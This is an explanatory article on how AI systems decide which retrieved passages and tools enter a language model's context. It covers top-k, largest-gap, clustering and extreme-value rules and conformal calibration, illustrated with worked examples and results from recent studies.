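# Statistical guarantees on how much context an AI system admits

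## What is decided when a system chooses what its model reads?

A large language model answers a request using what it learned in training and its context, which is the text it receives with the request. In most working systems, software assembles that context. It may search a document collection for relevant passages, list the tools the model could call (such as a database lookup or a refund function), and carry over the output of earlier tool calls. This usually produces more material than the model should read, so the system needs a rule for choosing what to include. Often the rule is to keep a fixed number of items, such as the five best-matching passages, and an engineer sets that number by trial. Statistics offers rules with a guarantee, which is a proved bound on how often the rule discards something useful or on how much irrelevant material it lets through. Such a bound holds only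 under certain assumptions and only on average over certain things, and both limits matter in practice.

### From query to context

For documents, systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches first and the model then writes its answer from what the search found. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a typical version for *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*. A search engine, called the retriever, takes the query and returns documents. Software cuts these into overlapping windows of about 500 characters and scores each one. The team tried two scoring methods. One measures the similarity between numerical representations of the query and the window, and the other uses GPT-4o to rate the window's relevance between 0 and 1. Only windows that pass a threshold go into the prompt.

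The candidate pool is everything the system could show the model for one query. Each candidate gets a relevance score, and a higher score means the candidate is more likely to be useful. The admission rule determines from those scores which candidates enter the context. The simplest rule is top-k, which admits the k highest-scoring candidates, whatever their scores. A fixed threshold is nearly as simple. Other rules place the cutoff at a gap in the scores.

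Tools follow the same path, except that often no rule decides which ones to admit. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, the application asks each connected server for its tools and gets back a name, a description and an input format for each one. In the setup that *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes, the application then sends the whole list to the model, which chooses tools based only on those descriptions. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the tool descriptions in a PayPal deployment take up 140,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window, before the user has typed anything.

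A relevance score only estimates relevance, which is itself a yes-or-no label that a person or model has to assign. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, another language model assigned the labels, and a tenth of the sample was checked manually. Any guarantee about "relevant" passages therefore applies to passages that the labeller would call relevant.

### The cost of too little and too much

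Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) show both kinds of harm in *TRACER*. They measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right tool for the next step in customer-service tasks, from a registry of 128 tools. With all 128 in view, it was right 57.2% of the time. With five tools, chosen from what earlier successful runs did at a similar point, it was right 61.9% of the time and read 80% fewer tokens. With five tools chosen by how well their descriptions matched the conversation, it was right 27.7% of the time. The right tool was probably often missing from those five, since accuracy rose to 50.0% when the same matching rule chose 30 tools.

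In this test, removing unneeded tools raised the score by about 5 points, and a bad choice of five tools lowered it by about 30. The gain is also less robust than the loss, because the researchers fed the correct call back to the model after every step, so mistakes could not accumulate. When GPT-5.4 had to continue from its own calls, the better filter matched the full registry only once it admitted 23% of the tools.

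With documents, too, models sometimes do better with selected passages and sometimes with the full text. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct one. On synthetic tasks, the open model Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.975 from a few retrieved passages and 0.538 from the full text. On HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages, it scored higher from the full text (0.733) than from three retrieved chunks (0.590). The best amount can also differ between two questions about the same document. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) found that models located a paper's hypothesis better from 20 selected paragraphs than from the whole paper (0.49 against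 0.39 on a similar scale). For the statistical evidence behind the hypothesis, models did worse with five paragraphs than with the whole paper (0.20 against 0.24).

Researchers disagree about why extra text does harm. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) attribute the harm to length itself. They padded 1,000 exam questions to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the relevant text word for word in 970 of them, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it.

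Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran a different test on five small open models, hiding one fact in a long text and asking for it. Neutral filler barely lowered accuracy for four of the five. On one of those four, replacing the filler with statements in the same format as the evidence cut accuracy from nearly perfect to between 0.11 and 0.21, and most of the drop came from statements that gave a rival answer to the question. Liu also found that masking itself does harm, lowering accuracy by 46 points where the same filler, left visible, did not lower it at all. These results remove much of the support for a pure length effect in looking up facts. Length may still hurt reasoning, since padding with blank space lowered exam scores in Liu's tests too.

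Newer and larger models lose less accuracy when given more text. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, surrounded a source document with four others on the same topic that did not contain the answer. The accuracy of gpt-5-mini fell from 0.763 to 0.707, compared with 0.748 when the four added documents were random and about the same length. The accuracy of gemini-3.5-flash barely changed. *GraphNIAH* (2026) reports no statistically significant change for GPT-5.6-Luna or Gemini-3.8-Flash between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, although Gemini-3.8-Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%.

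On this evidence, context length is probably a minor problem for current models, apart from its cost, and near-miss material is a moderate one. Missing evidence is worse, because a model can make up for it only if it already knows the answer. These findings don't cover material that an adversary wrote or altered, which may do damage out of proportion to its length.

### Counting the two errors

An admission rule can leave out a relevant candidate or let in an unsuitable one. In an invented example, a query returns ten passages, and those ranked 1, 2, 4 and 6 are relevant. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the rule admits every passage down to that row.

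| Rank | Score | Relevant? | Recall | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | yes | 2/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | no | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.79 | yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | no | 3/4 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 0.60 | yes | 4/4 | 2/6 |
| 7 | 0.55 | no | 4/4 | 3/7 |
| 8 | 0.51 | no | 4/4 | 4/8 |
| 9 | 0.47 | no | 4/4 | 5/9 |
| 10 | 0.40 | no | 4/4 | 6/10 |

Recall is the share of the relevant candidates that the rule admits. The false discovery proportion is the share of the admitted candidates that should have stayed out. Writing $A$ for the admitted set and $R$ for the relevant set,

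$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{false discovery proportion} = \frac{|A \setminus R|}{\max(1, |A|)}.$$

The maximum in the second formula makes the proportion zero when the rule admits nothing. A top-5 rule admits three of the four relevant passages, so its recall is 3/4. The other two passages it admits, at ranks 3 and 5, are irrelevant, so its false discovery proportion is 2/5.

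No cutoff here gives both full recall and a false discovery proportion of zero, because an irrelevant passage at rank 3 outscores two relevant ones. Recall never falls as the cutoff moves down the list, but the false discovery proportion can rise or fall (from top-3 to top-6, it is 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, and 1/3). Top-6 beats top-5 on both measures for this query, but it may not for the next one.

Both quantities describe a single query, while guarantees concern their long-run counterparts. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the false discovery proportion, and coverage is the probability that a relevant candidate is admitted. Coverage is similar to average recall but not identical. Suppose one query has ten relevant passages and the rule admits all of them, while another has only one and the rule misses it. Average recall is 50%, but the rule has admitted ten of the eleven relevant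 passages, or 91%. A system can therefore have high coverage while failing on most of the queries that depend on one piece of evidence.

A system can easily avoid either error if it ignores the other. It can reach a coverage of 1 by admitting the entire pool, or an FDR of 0 by admitting nothing. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) gives an example of what measuring only one error can hide. When the keyword search method BM25 retrieved 100 items instead of 10, the retrieval success rate rose from 94% to 100%, while the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 66% to 50%.

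### Learning from labelled examples

When a real query arrives, the "Relevant?" column is blank and the system has only the ten scores. A score of 0.60 has no fixed meaning, since it might be strong evidence from one scoring model and noise from another. To interpret the scores, the methods with guarantees use a calibration set, a collection of labeled past examples used only to set the cutoff. These examples are kept separate from the training data because a scoring model tends to perform better on examples it was trained on than on new ones.

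The past can inform the present only if the two are alike in some respect, and the assumption of exchangeability makes this precise. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines a list of random quantities $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ as exchangeable if every reordering of the list has the same joint distribution. This means that if someone shuffled the calibration examples together with the new one, the values would not help anyone guess which was new. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that their methods need only exchangeability, the weaker condition.

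Suppose a system scores 99 relevant calibration passages and one new relevant passage, with no ties. If the hundred scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any of the hundred ranks, so the chance that it is the lowest is exactly 1 in 100. This holds however bad the scoring model is and however the scores are distributed. Conformal prediction, the family of methods behind many of these guarantees, relies on this fact.

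The exchangeability assumption can fail without anyone noticing, for example when users start asking about other things or someone adds documents to the collection. Scores for passages from the same query also tend to rise and fall together, since a vaguely worded query lowers the scores of all its relevant passages. Four hundred labelled passages from ten queries therefore carry much less information than four hundred passages from four hundred queries, and whole queries are more plausibly exchangeable than single passages. Chakraborty and colleagues used separate topics for calibration and testing, but their guarantee is for a single labelled passage and assumes that it is exchangeable with the calibration passages.

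Methods that limit irrelevant material usually start from a null hypothesis, a default claim that they reject only if the data make it implausible. Here, each candidate has its own null hypothesis, "this candidate is irrelevant". A p-value measures how surprising the candidate's score would be if that claim were true. Formally, it is a number $p$ between 0 and 1 such that, when the null hypothesis is true, $P(p \le u) \le u$ for every $u$ between 0 and 1.

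A p-value can be computed directly from ranks. Suppose the calibration set contains 99 irrelevant passages, two of which score 0.86 or more, and a new passage scores 0.86. Adding the new passage to both counts gives it a p-value of (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. A p-value computed this way, from a rank among irrelevant calibration items, is called a conformal p-value.

A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the passage has a 3% chance of being irrelevant. The passage scoring 0.86 in the table is irrelevant, yet a rule that admits every passage with a p-value of at most 0.05 would include it. The size of the pool also matters. If 990 of 1,000 candidates are irrelevant, that rule could admit about 50 irrelevant passages on average and at most ten relevant ones. Small p-values for single candidates therefore do not by themselves keep the false discovery rate low.

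### What a guarantee averages over

"At least 90% coverage" can mean several things, depending on what is allowed to vary. The tolerated error rate, $\alpha$, is 0.1 here.

The most common version is the marginal guarantee, $P(\text{relevant candidate admitted}) \ge 1 - \alpha$, where the probability is taken over both new queries and the calibration set that happened to be collected. Chakraborty and colleagues give this guarantee. Because it averages over both, coverage can still be poor for some queries or some calibration sets. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a cutoff with 96% coverage and the other half to one with 84%. The average is 90%, so a 90% marginal guarantee holds, but a team collects only one calibration set and may have 84% coverage until it collects another.

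A high-probability guarantee deals with that case by requiring that, for all but a small fraction $\delta$ of the calibration sets one might draw, the cutoff has coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$ on future queries. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) calls such guarantees training-conditional and describes them as more appealing than marginal ones. That seems right for someone about to deploy a single fixed cutoff. The stronger guarantee requires a more cautious cutoff or more labelled data.

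Even then, the guarantee is still an average over queries. Suppose every query has the same number of relevant passages, and coverage is 99% on nine queries in ten but 9% on the rest. Overall coverage is exactly 90%. A per-query guarantee would rule this out by requiring coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$ on each query; *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the general form, coverage conditional on the test point. In practice, when Chakraborty and colleagues applied one fixed similarity threshold to every query, coverage averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across queries. A person who asks one question cares about coverage on that question, which a marginal guarantee does not bound. For the ten-passage query in the table, a 90% marginal guarantee allows a rule that drops the passage at rank 6, or one that drops all four relevant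 passages, as long as coverage on other queries keeps the average at 90% or above.

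## How do common adaptive cutoffs choose a number, and what do they promise?

Top-k admits the same number of passages for every query, although one query may need a single passage and another may need fifty. Adaptive cutoffs vary the number with the query. Most use only the query's sorted scores and infer from their shape where the relevant passages end. They need no labelled examples and add only milliseconds to a request, but they don't guarantee an error level fixed in advance, such as a recall of 90%.

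### The largest gap

The simplest adaptive rule sorts passages by score and cuts at the largest gap between consecutive scores. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) call it Adaptive-k in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*. They expect relevant passages to form a high-scoring group, separated from the rest by a gap.

For the ten passages in the earlier table, the differences between consecutive scores are 0.03, 0.02, 0.07, 0.17, 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.07. The largest, 0.17, is between 0.79 and 0.62, so the rule admits the four passages that score 0.79 or higher. Its recall is 3/4 and its false discovery proportion is 1/4.

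If the fifth score rises from 0.62 to 0.72 and nothing else changes, the drop after rank 4 shrinks to 0.07 and the drop after rank 5 grows to 0.12, so the rule admits five passages. Recall stays at 3/4, but the false discovery proportion rises to 2/5. Changing the embedding model (the model that turns text into the numerical representations being compared) could easily shift a score that much. Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also write a passage to create a misleading gap.

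The rule also cannot return an empty list. Suppose a query has no relevant passage and its best scores are 0.41, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.35, with all later gaps smaller than 0.04. The largest gap comes after the second passage, so the rule admits two irrelevant passages and the false discovery proportion is 1.

Taguchi and colleagues adjust the rule to ignore gaps among the lowest-scoring 10% of candidates, where one very poor passage could otherwise make it admit nearly everything. They also admit five more passages after the gap, in case the gap came too early. That buffer is small in a pool of a thousand, but it would bring the total to nine in the ten-passage example.

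They tested this version on 300 factual questions, each with about 110,000 tokens of text. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer, averaged over three datasets.

| Model | No text | Largest gap | Top 1,000 tokens | Top 5,000 tokens | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0 | 69.7 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.0 | 73.3 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 50.3 |
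| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.3 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.3 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 79.3 |

The gap rule used about 930 tokens per question, 99% fewer than the full text. It raised accuracy by more than 20 points for the two OpenAI models, but those models did worse with the full text than with no text at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which handled the full text well, lost 14 points under the gap rule. A fixed budget of 1,000 tokens did about as well as the gap rule for every model, so the saving came mostly from using less text and hardly at all from adjusting the amount for each query.

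Adaptation should matter more when the amount of evidence varies, so the team used HoloBench, whose questions require collecting many facts from a long text. They varied the relevant material from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. The gap rule found between 66% and 76% of the relevant passages at every amount. With Self-Route, which asks the model whether the top 5,000 tokens are enough and otherwise supplies the full text, that share fell from 66% to 22%. GPT-4o's answers averaged 37.3 points out of 100 with the gap rule and 29.8 with Self-Route. They averaged 38.6 with a fixed cutoff of 25,000 tokens, which used less text, but an engineer would have had to know in advance to choose that cutoff.

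The recall of about 70% at every level is only an average on one benchmark, so it does not guarantee similar recall in other settings. Recall varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 to 38 percentage points. On HotpotQA, one of the factual datasets, changing the embedding model cut the rule's recall from 71% to 5.5%. *ViSAR* (2026), which tests ways to select document pages, reports that a largest-gap rule sometimes lowered accuracy significantly and occasionally admitted very many pages.

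### Clusters and elbows

Several rules are meant to make the gap less sensitive to one score. *Bridging Semantic Gaps in RAG through Generated Context Knowledge Fusion* (2026) measures how many standard deviations each drop is from the average drop and cuts at the first drop that stands out. In the ten-passage example, the drop of 0.17 is 2.6 standard deviations above average. If no drop stands out, the method still picks a number by cutting where the curve bends most.

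Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval (CAR), which Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval*, built for Coinbase's developer documentation, first groups the ranked candidates with a standard clustering algorithm. It considers a cutoff only where one group ends and another begins. If $g_i$ is the gap just before rank $i$ and the pool has $N$ candidates, the boundary at rank $i$ scores

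$$\frac{g_i}{\max_j g_j} + \frac{i}{N},$$

where the maximum runs over the boundaries. CAR admits everything above the highest-scoring boundary, or the whole pool if there is no boundary. The team calls the second term a position penalty. Its effect is to favour later cutoffs, so that an early gap does not discard too much.

The second term can be as large as the first, so a small score change at the bottom of the list can move the cutoff. Suppose the clustering puts ranks 1–4, 5–9 and 10 of the example into three groups. The boundary at rank 5 scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the boundary at rank 10 scores 0.07/0.17 + 1 = 1.41, so CAR admits four passages. If the last passage, which is irrelevant, scored 0.38 instead of 0.40, the boundary at rank 10 would score 1.53 and CAR would admit nine.

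On 1,400 real queries, CAR admitted about 16 of 40 candidates on average and used 13,477 tokens, 61% fewer than admitting all 40. A fixed top-16, the fairer comparison, used 14,896 tokens. An automatic grader gave CAR a hallucination score of 0.10 and top-16 a score of 0.16 (lower is better). Answer relevance was 0.89 for CAR and 0.87 for top-16. This is the best evidence in these studies that varying the number of candidates helps even when the average stays the same, although Xu and colleagues give no margins of error.

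CAR did less well in Xu and colleagues' retrieval test, which used 600 queries with one correct document each. On the 300 clean queries, CAR included that document 98% of the time, with 2.1 candidates on average. On the 300 reworded, harder queries, it included the document 69% of the time, compared with 87% for top-10. Xu and colleagues still rank CAR first on the harder set because their summary score divides accuracy by the logarithm of one plus the number of candidates. For an application that fails without the right document, top-10 would be the better choice on those queries.

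Elbow rules place the cutoff where a steep decline in scores becomes shallow. A common method is to draw a straight line from the first score to the last and pick the score furthest from it. In the ten-passage example, the score at rank 3 is as far above the line as the score at rank 5 is below it, so one reasonable version of the rule would admit three passages and another would admit five. Autocut, a feature of the Weaviate search database, cuts where the scores first depart from a straight decline.

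*heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Chouhan and Gertz, 2025) compared such rules on 20 clinical cases, in which the system had to find the sentences in a patient's notes that answered a question. It measured precision $P$, the share of admitted items that are relevant (one minus the false discovery proportion), and F1, which combines precision with recall $R$, the share of relevant items admitted, as $2PR/(P+R)$. Autocut reached an F1 of only 0.27 because it found 22% of the essential sentences. A version that looks for large changes between successive scores reached 0.34. The elbow rule and a fixed top-10 both reached 0.50, and admitting every sentence reached 0.49, a difference too small to distinguish with 20 cases.

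### Where the scores turn to noise

Another approach models what irrelevant scores look like and admits the candidates that don't fit. Bahri, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Surprise*, take the model from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. A theorem in that field concerns the excess, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold $u$. For many distributions, excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution as $u$ rises:

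$$P(\text{excess} > x) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how slowly the tail thins out. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$.

Surprise first sets aside the highest scores, which probably belong to relevant candidates, one at a time for as long as this improves the fit. It then trims the lowest scores in the same way, which sets $u$, and fits $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to the remaining scores. Finally, it gives every candidate a p-value, the fitted probability that an irrelevant score would exceed $u$ by at least as much as the candidate's score does. The method is named after the negative logarithm of this p-value. Unlike the gap rule, it can decide to admit no candidates.

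Suppose the procedure sets aside the top four of the ten passages and takes $u = 0.40$. The other six exceed 0.40 by 0.125 on average. With $\xi = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.125$, the passage scoring 0.79 gets a p-value of $e^{-0.39/0.125} = 0.044$ and the one scoring 0.62 gets 0.17, so a cutoff of 0.05 admits four passages. A curve with $\xi = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.0625$ has the same average excess but a heavier tail, and six scores are far too few to tell the two curves apart. Under the second curve, the passage scoring 0.79 gets a p-value of 0.059, so the rule drops it even though it is relevant.

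The error rate therefore depends on the assumption that irrelevant scores follow the fitted curve, even beyond the range of scores used to fit it. Bahri and colleagues also assume that relevant results usually outrank irrelevant ones and that most of the list is irrelevant. If the first step sets aside some high-scoring irrelevant candidates, the fitted tail tends to be too short and the p-values too small. A conformal p-value does not require a fitted curve because it is a rank.

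The experiments do not test the error rate, because the team chose cutoffs by searching for the best accuracy or F1. Surprise did best where the right answer was often to return nothing. In one task, about half of the 1,003 queries had a matching document in the index. Surprise handled 61% of the queries correctly, compared with 57% for the best alternative and 50% for a fixed k. On Robust04, a standard collection of news searches, its F1 was barely higher than that of the best fixed k (0.251 against 0.248 with one search method, and 0.268 against 0.263 with another).

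*Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (Song, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same family of curves to decide where the noise begins. For each candidate cutoff, it fits a curve to the scores below that cutoff and measures the mismatch. It chooses the cutoff with the smallest mismatch, on the reasoning that relevant items left in the tail would worsen the fit. It searches only near the bend in the score curve, which cut the running time from 41 to 4 milliseconds.

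The argument assumes that the ratio of relevant to irrelevant items rises with the score. The two densities then cross at most once, and irrelevant items outnumber relevant ones below the crossing. Song and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic when this assumption is mildly violated. Even when the assumption holds, some items below the crossing can be relevant, so the crossing gives no bound on recall.

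On three question-answering datasets, the new method reached an F1 of about 66%, compared with 44% to 52% for Adaptive-k. An oracle that used the true labels to pick the best cutoff for each query reached 68% to 69%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the method finds a boundary, because the oracle admitted about 96% of the relevant items at a precision of only 52% to 54%. If about half of a pool is relevant, admitting all of it also gives an F1 of 67%. The gain in answer accuracy was smaller, from an average of 57.8% with Adaptive-k to 61.6% with the new method.

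### Correcting for chance

A long shortlist is likely to contain something useful even if software picks it at random. Bits-over-Random, which *The 99% Success Paradox* introduces, corrects for this. It counts a query as a success if the shortlist contains at least one relevant item, and compares the observed success rate with that of a random shortlist of the same length:

$$\text{BoR} = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}, \qquad P_{\text{rand}} = 1 - \binom{N-R}{K} \Big/ \binom{N}{K},$$

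for $K$ items from a pool of $N$ with $R$ relevant ones. Zero bits means no better than chance, and each further bit means twice as good. When relevant items are rare, doubling the list without raising the success rate costs about one bit.

The measure can be close to zero in small pools. A random choice of four of the ten passages includes a relevant one 93% of the time, so even a perfect rule scores only 0.11 bits. For an agent with 58 tools, four of them useful for the task, a perfect list of 5 scores 1.7 bits, a perfect list of 20 scores 0.28, and showing all 58 scores zero. As a rule of thumb, a selection rule can do little better than chance once $KR/N$, the average number of relevant items in a random list, reaches 3 to 5.

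Bits-over-Random gives no credit for finding more than one relevant item. In the paper's example, 10 of a library's 1,000 books are relevant. A librarian who returns 12 books, 4 of them relevant, scores 3.13 bits, and one who returns 20, 6 of them relevant, scores 2.45. Both lists succeed, so only their length affects the scores. The measure therefore suits a task with one correct tool better than a question whose evidence is spread over several passages.

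The same group used the measure to train a shortlist rule in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026). A small program goes down the ranked tools and decides after each one whether to stop. If the final list contains the right tool, the reward is the number of bits that a success at that length is worth. Otherwise, the reward is zero. Training requires queries labelled with their correct tools.

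On a registry of 370 tools, the learned rule showed 7.4 tools on average and included the right one for 90.3% of test queries. Fixed lists of 50 and 20 tools included it for 90.8% and 87.5%. With a better scoring model, the learned rule showed 1.4 tools on average and included the right one for 85.0% of queries, compared with 97.5% for a fixed list of five. With a poor scoring model on another benchmark, it showed 81 of 100 tools. The reward favours short lists but does not guarantee a miss rate below a chosen level.

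Repantis and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose a tool from lists made by a retrained rule, which included 2.2 tools on average. When the right tool was on the list, Claude picked it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when the lists were always five tools long. Part of that difference probably arises because the shorter lists contained the right tool mainly for easier queries. Over all queries, Claude picked the right tool slightly more often from the five-tool lists (73.3% against 71.7%), since they left it out less often.

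### What the scores cannot settle

A rule that uses only the scores must make the same choice whenever the scores are the same. If only the passage at rank 6 were relevant in the example, with the same ten scores, the largest-gap rule would still admit the top four, giving a recall of 0 and a false discovery proportion of 1. Any score-only rule that leaves a passage out can also have a recall of 0, however well it models the curve, because that passage could be the only relevant one. To guarantee an error level, a rule needs either an assumption about how scores relate to relevance, as in Surprise, or labelled examples.

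Xia, Yamangil and Wang (2026), in *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems*, use labels to set a cutoff for each type of question before any search. They sorted 6,820 past queries from a personal-injury law service into 80 clusters and sampled 21 queries from each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every page in the case file for relevance. For each sampled query, the team found the depth beyond which further pages hardly improved a standard measure of ranking quality. Each cluster's cutoff is the mean of these depths plus two standard deviations, up to a limit of 100. Queries with wording such as "list all" get a cutoff of 100 regardless of cluster.

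In a live test against the service's fixed depth, the method raised F1 by 36.6% and token use by 51.2%. It saved tokens only on simple queries, by 14% to 41% across the paper's comparisons. The fixed depth had apparently been too small for many questions, so the method mostly added context.

Xia and colleagues intend the two standard deviations to capture about 95% of the relevant documents. If the depths in a cluster followed a bell curve, the cutoff would be deep enough for about 98% of its queries. If nothing is assumed about how the depths are distributed, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the cutoff is deep enough for at least 80% of queries, and only when it is computed from the true mean and standard deviation rather than estimates from 21 queries.

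Setting the cutoff to the largest of the same 21 labelled depths would be simpler and could support a stronger statement. If a new query is exchangeable with the 21 labelled queries in its cluster, the chance that it needs a greater depth than all of them is at most 1 in 22. This cutoff would therefore be deep enough for at least 95.4% of new queries on average, whatever the distribution of depths.

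## How can a cutoff be set so that relevant evidence is rarely lost?

The cutoff at the deepest of 21 labelled depths had a guarantee because a new query's depth is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. The same reasoning applies to places other than the last, so an engineer can first choose a tolerated miss rate and then use the labelled examples to find the cutoff. Split conformal filtering does this with the scores of relevant passages. "Split" refers to the separation of these calibration examples from the training data.

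### The rank rule and its proof

Conformal methods usually work with nonconformity scores, which are lower for more relevant items. One minus the relevance score will do. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the nonconformity scores of $n$ relevant calibration snippets (short passages), let $\alpha$ be the tolerated miss rate, and let

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold $\tau$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ scores, and the filter admits every candidate whose nonconformity score is at most $\tau$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no such score and the filter has to admit everything.

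Now take a new relevant snippet with score $s_{n+1}$, exchangeable with the calibration snippets, and assume for the moment that there are no ties. Among all $n+1$ scores, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. If its rank is $k$ or lower, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so $\tau$ lies above it and the filter admits the snippet. If its rank is higher than $k$, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, including $\tau$, and the filter drops it. Therefore

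$$P(s_{n+1} \le \tau) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to coverage, so without ties coverage can't be much above the target either. Ties can only raise coverage, because the filter admits every snippet that scores exactly $\tau$. The argument doesn't involve the irrelevant snippets, so it doesn't limit how many of them the filter admits.

With 19 calibration snippets and $\alpha = 0.10$, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and coverage is exactly 18/20. Suppose the 18th smallest nonconformity score is 0.42, which puts the cutoff at a relevance score of 0.58. In the ten-passage example, six passages score at least 0.58. The filter admits all four relevant passages and two irrelevant ones, so recall is 4/4 and the false discovery proportion is 1/3. A different calibration set might have put the cutoff at 0.65, which would have excluded the relevant passage at rank 6.

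The "+1" in the formula matters when there are few calibration snippets. With 20 snippets, a plain 90th percentile picks the 18th smallest score and covers 18/21, or 85.7%, while the formula picks the 19th and covers 90.5%. A 90% target needs at least 9 relevant calibration snippets, a 95% target needs 19 and a 99% target needs 99. With fewer, the filter admits everything.

These are minimums, and a system that only just meets them can end up with coverage well below its target. If the 19 snippets are independent, the cutoff's true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and about one set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 999 snippets, the standard deviation is about one point.

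### The rule on real retrieval results

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the rule on two retrieval collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME. They used 1,440 snippets for calibration and 740 for testing from NeuCLIR, and 1,710 for calibration and 560 for testing from RAGTIME. Only the relevant snippets in each set are used to set the threshold or measure coverage. They filtered the snippets once by cosine similarity, using the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and once by GPT-4o's ratings. Llama 3.3-70B labelled the snippets and later wrote the answers.

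Both filters met or slightly exceeded their coverage targets, which ranged from 60% to 95%. GPT-4o tends to give many snippets the same rating, so its cutoff could move only in jumps. On NeuCLIR the team also measured answer quality with ARGUE F1, which compares an answer with key facts people had listed for the topic.

| Target coverage | Text removed (embedding) | Answer quality (embedding) | Text removed (GPT-4o) | Answer quality (GPT-4o) |
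|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

The gains at 95% and 90% are statistically significant but small. The clearer benefit is a shorter context with no loss of quality. The paper's headline result, a context two to three times shorter, requires either GPT-4o's ratings or a looser target, because the embedding filter removed less than a quarter of the text at 95%. GPT-4o has to read every snippet to rate it, so filtering with it shortens the context but doesn't necessarily save money.

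For comparison, the team tried rules without calibration. Keeping the top 30 snippets for each query removed 30% of the text and retained 76% of the relevant snippets, while keeping the top 25 retained 68%. The fixed threshold mentioned earlier, a cosine similarity of 0.50, removed 35% of the text and also retained 76% of the relevant snippets on average. A threshold of 0.60 retained only 43%.

The cosine comparison is puzzling because the conformal filter on embeddings is itself a fixed cosine threshold. At the 90% target it removed 35% of the text, exactly as much as the 0.50 threshold, so the two should keep about the same snippets. Part of the gap may come from averaging over queries in one case and over snippets in the other. Calibration only finds the threshold that meets the target, so it cannot make one fixed threshold better than another at the same value or narrow the spread across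 queries.

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered passages using a language model's estimate that each passage supports a given claim. A threshold tuned on the test data reached about 91% coverage and admitted 3.07 passages on average. The conformal threshold reached 92.1% coverage with 3.26 passages, without using the test labels.

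### One snippet or all the evidence

The guarantee so far covers one relevant snippet picked at random, but many questions need several. Suppose every query has four relevant snippets and the filter loses 10% of relevant snippets overall. The share of queries that keep all four can then range from 60%, if no query loses more than one, to 90%, if every query that loses any loses all four. If the losses are independent, it is about 66%.

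Pooling snippets from different queries also makes the exchangeability assumption less plausible. As an extreme example, suppose there are five calibration queries with 40 relevant snippets each, and all the relevant snippets of a query have the same score. For a 90% target, the formula sets the cutoff at the 181st smallest of the 200 scores, which belongs to the hardest of the five queries. A sixth query is harder than all five with probability 1/6, and the filter then loses all its relevant snippets, so coverage is 83.3%.

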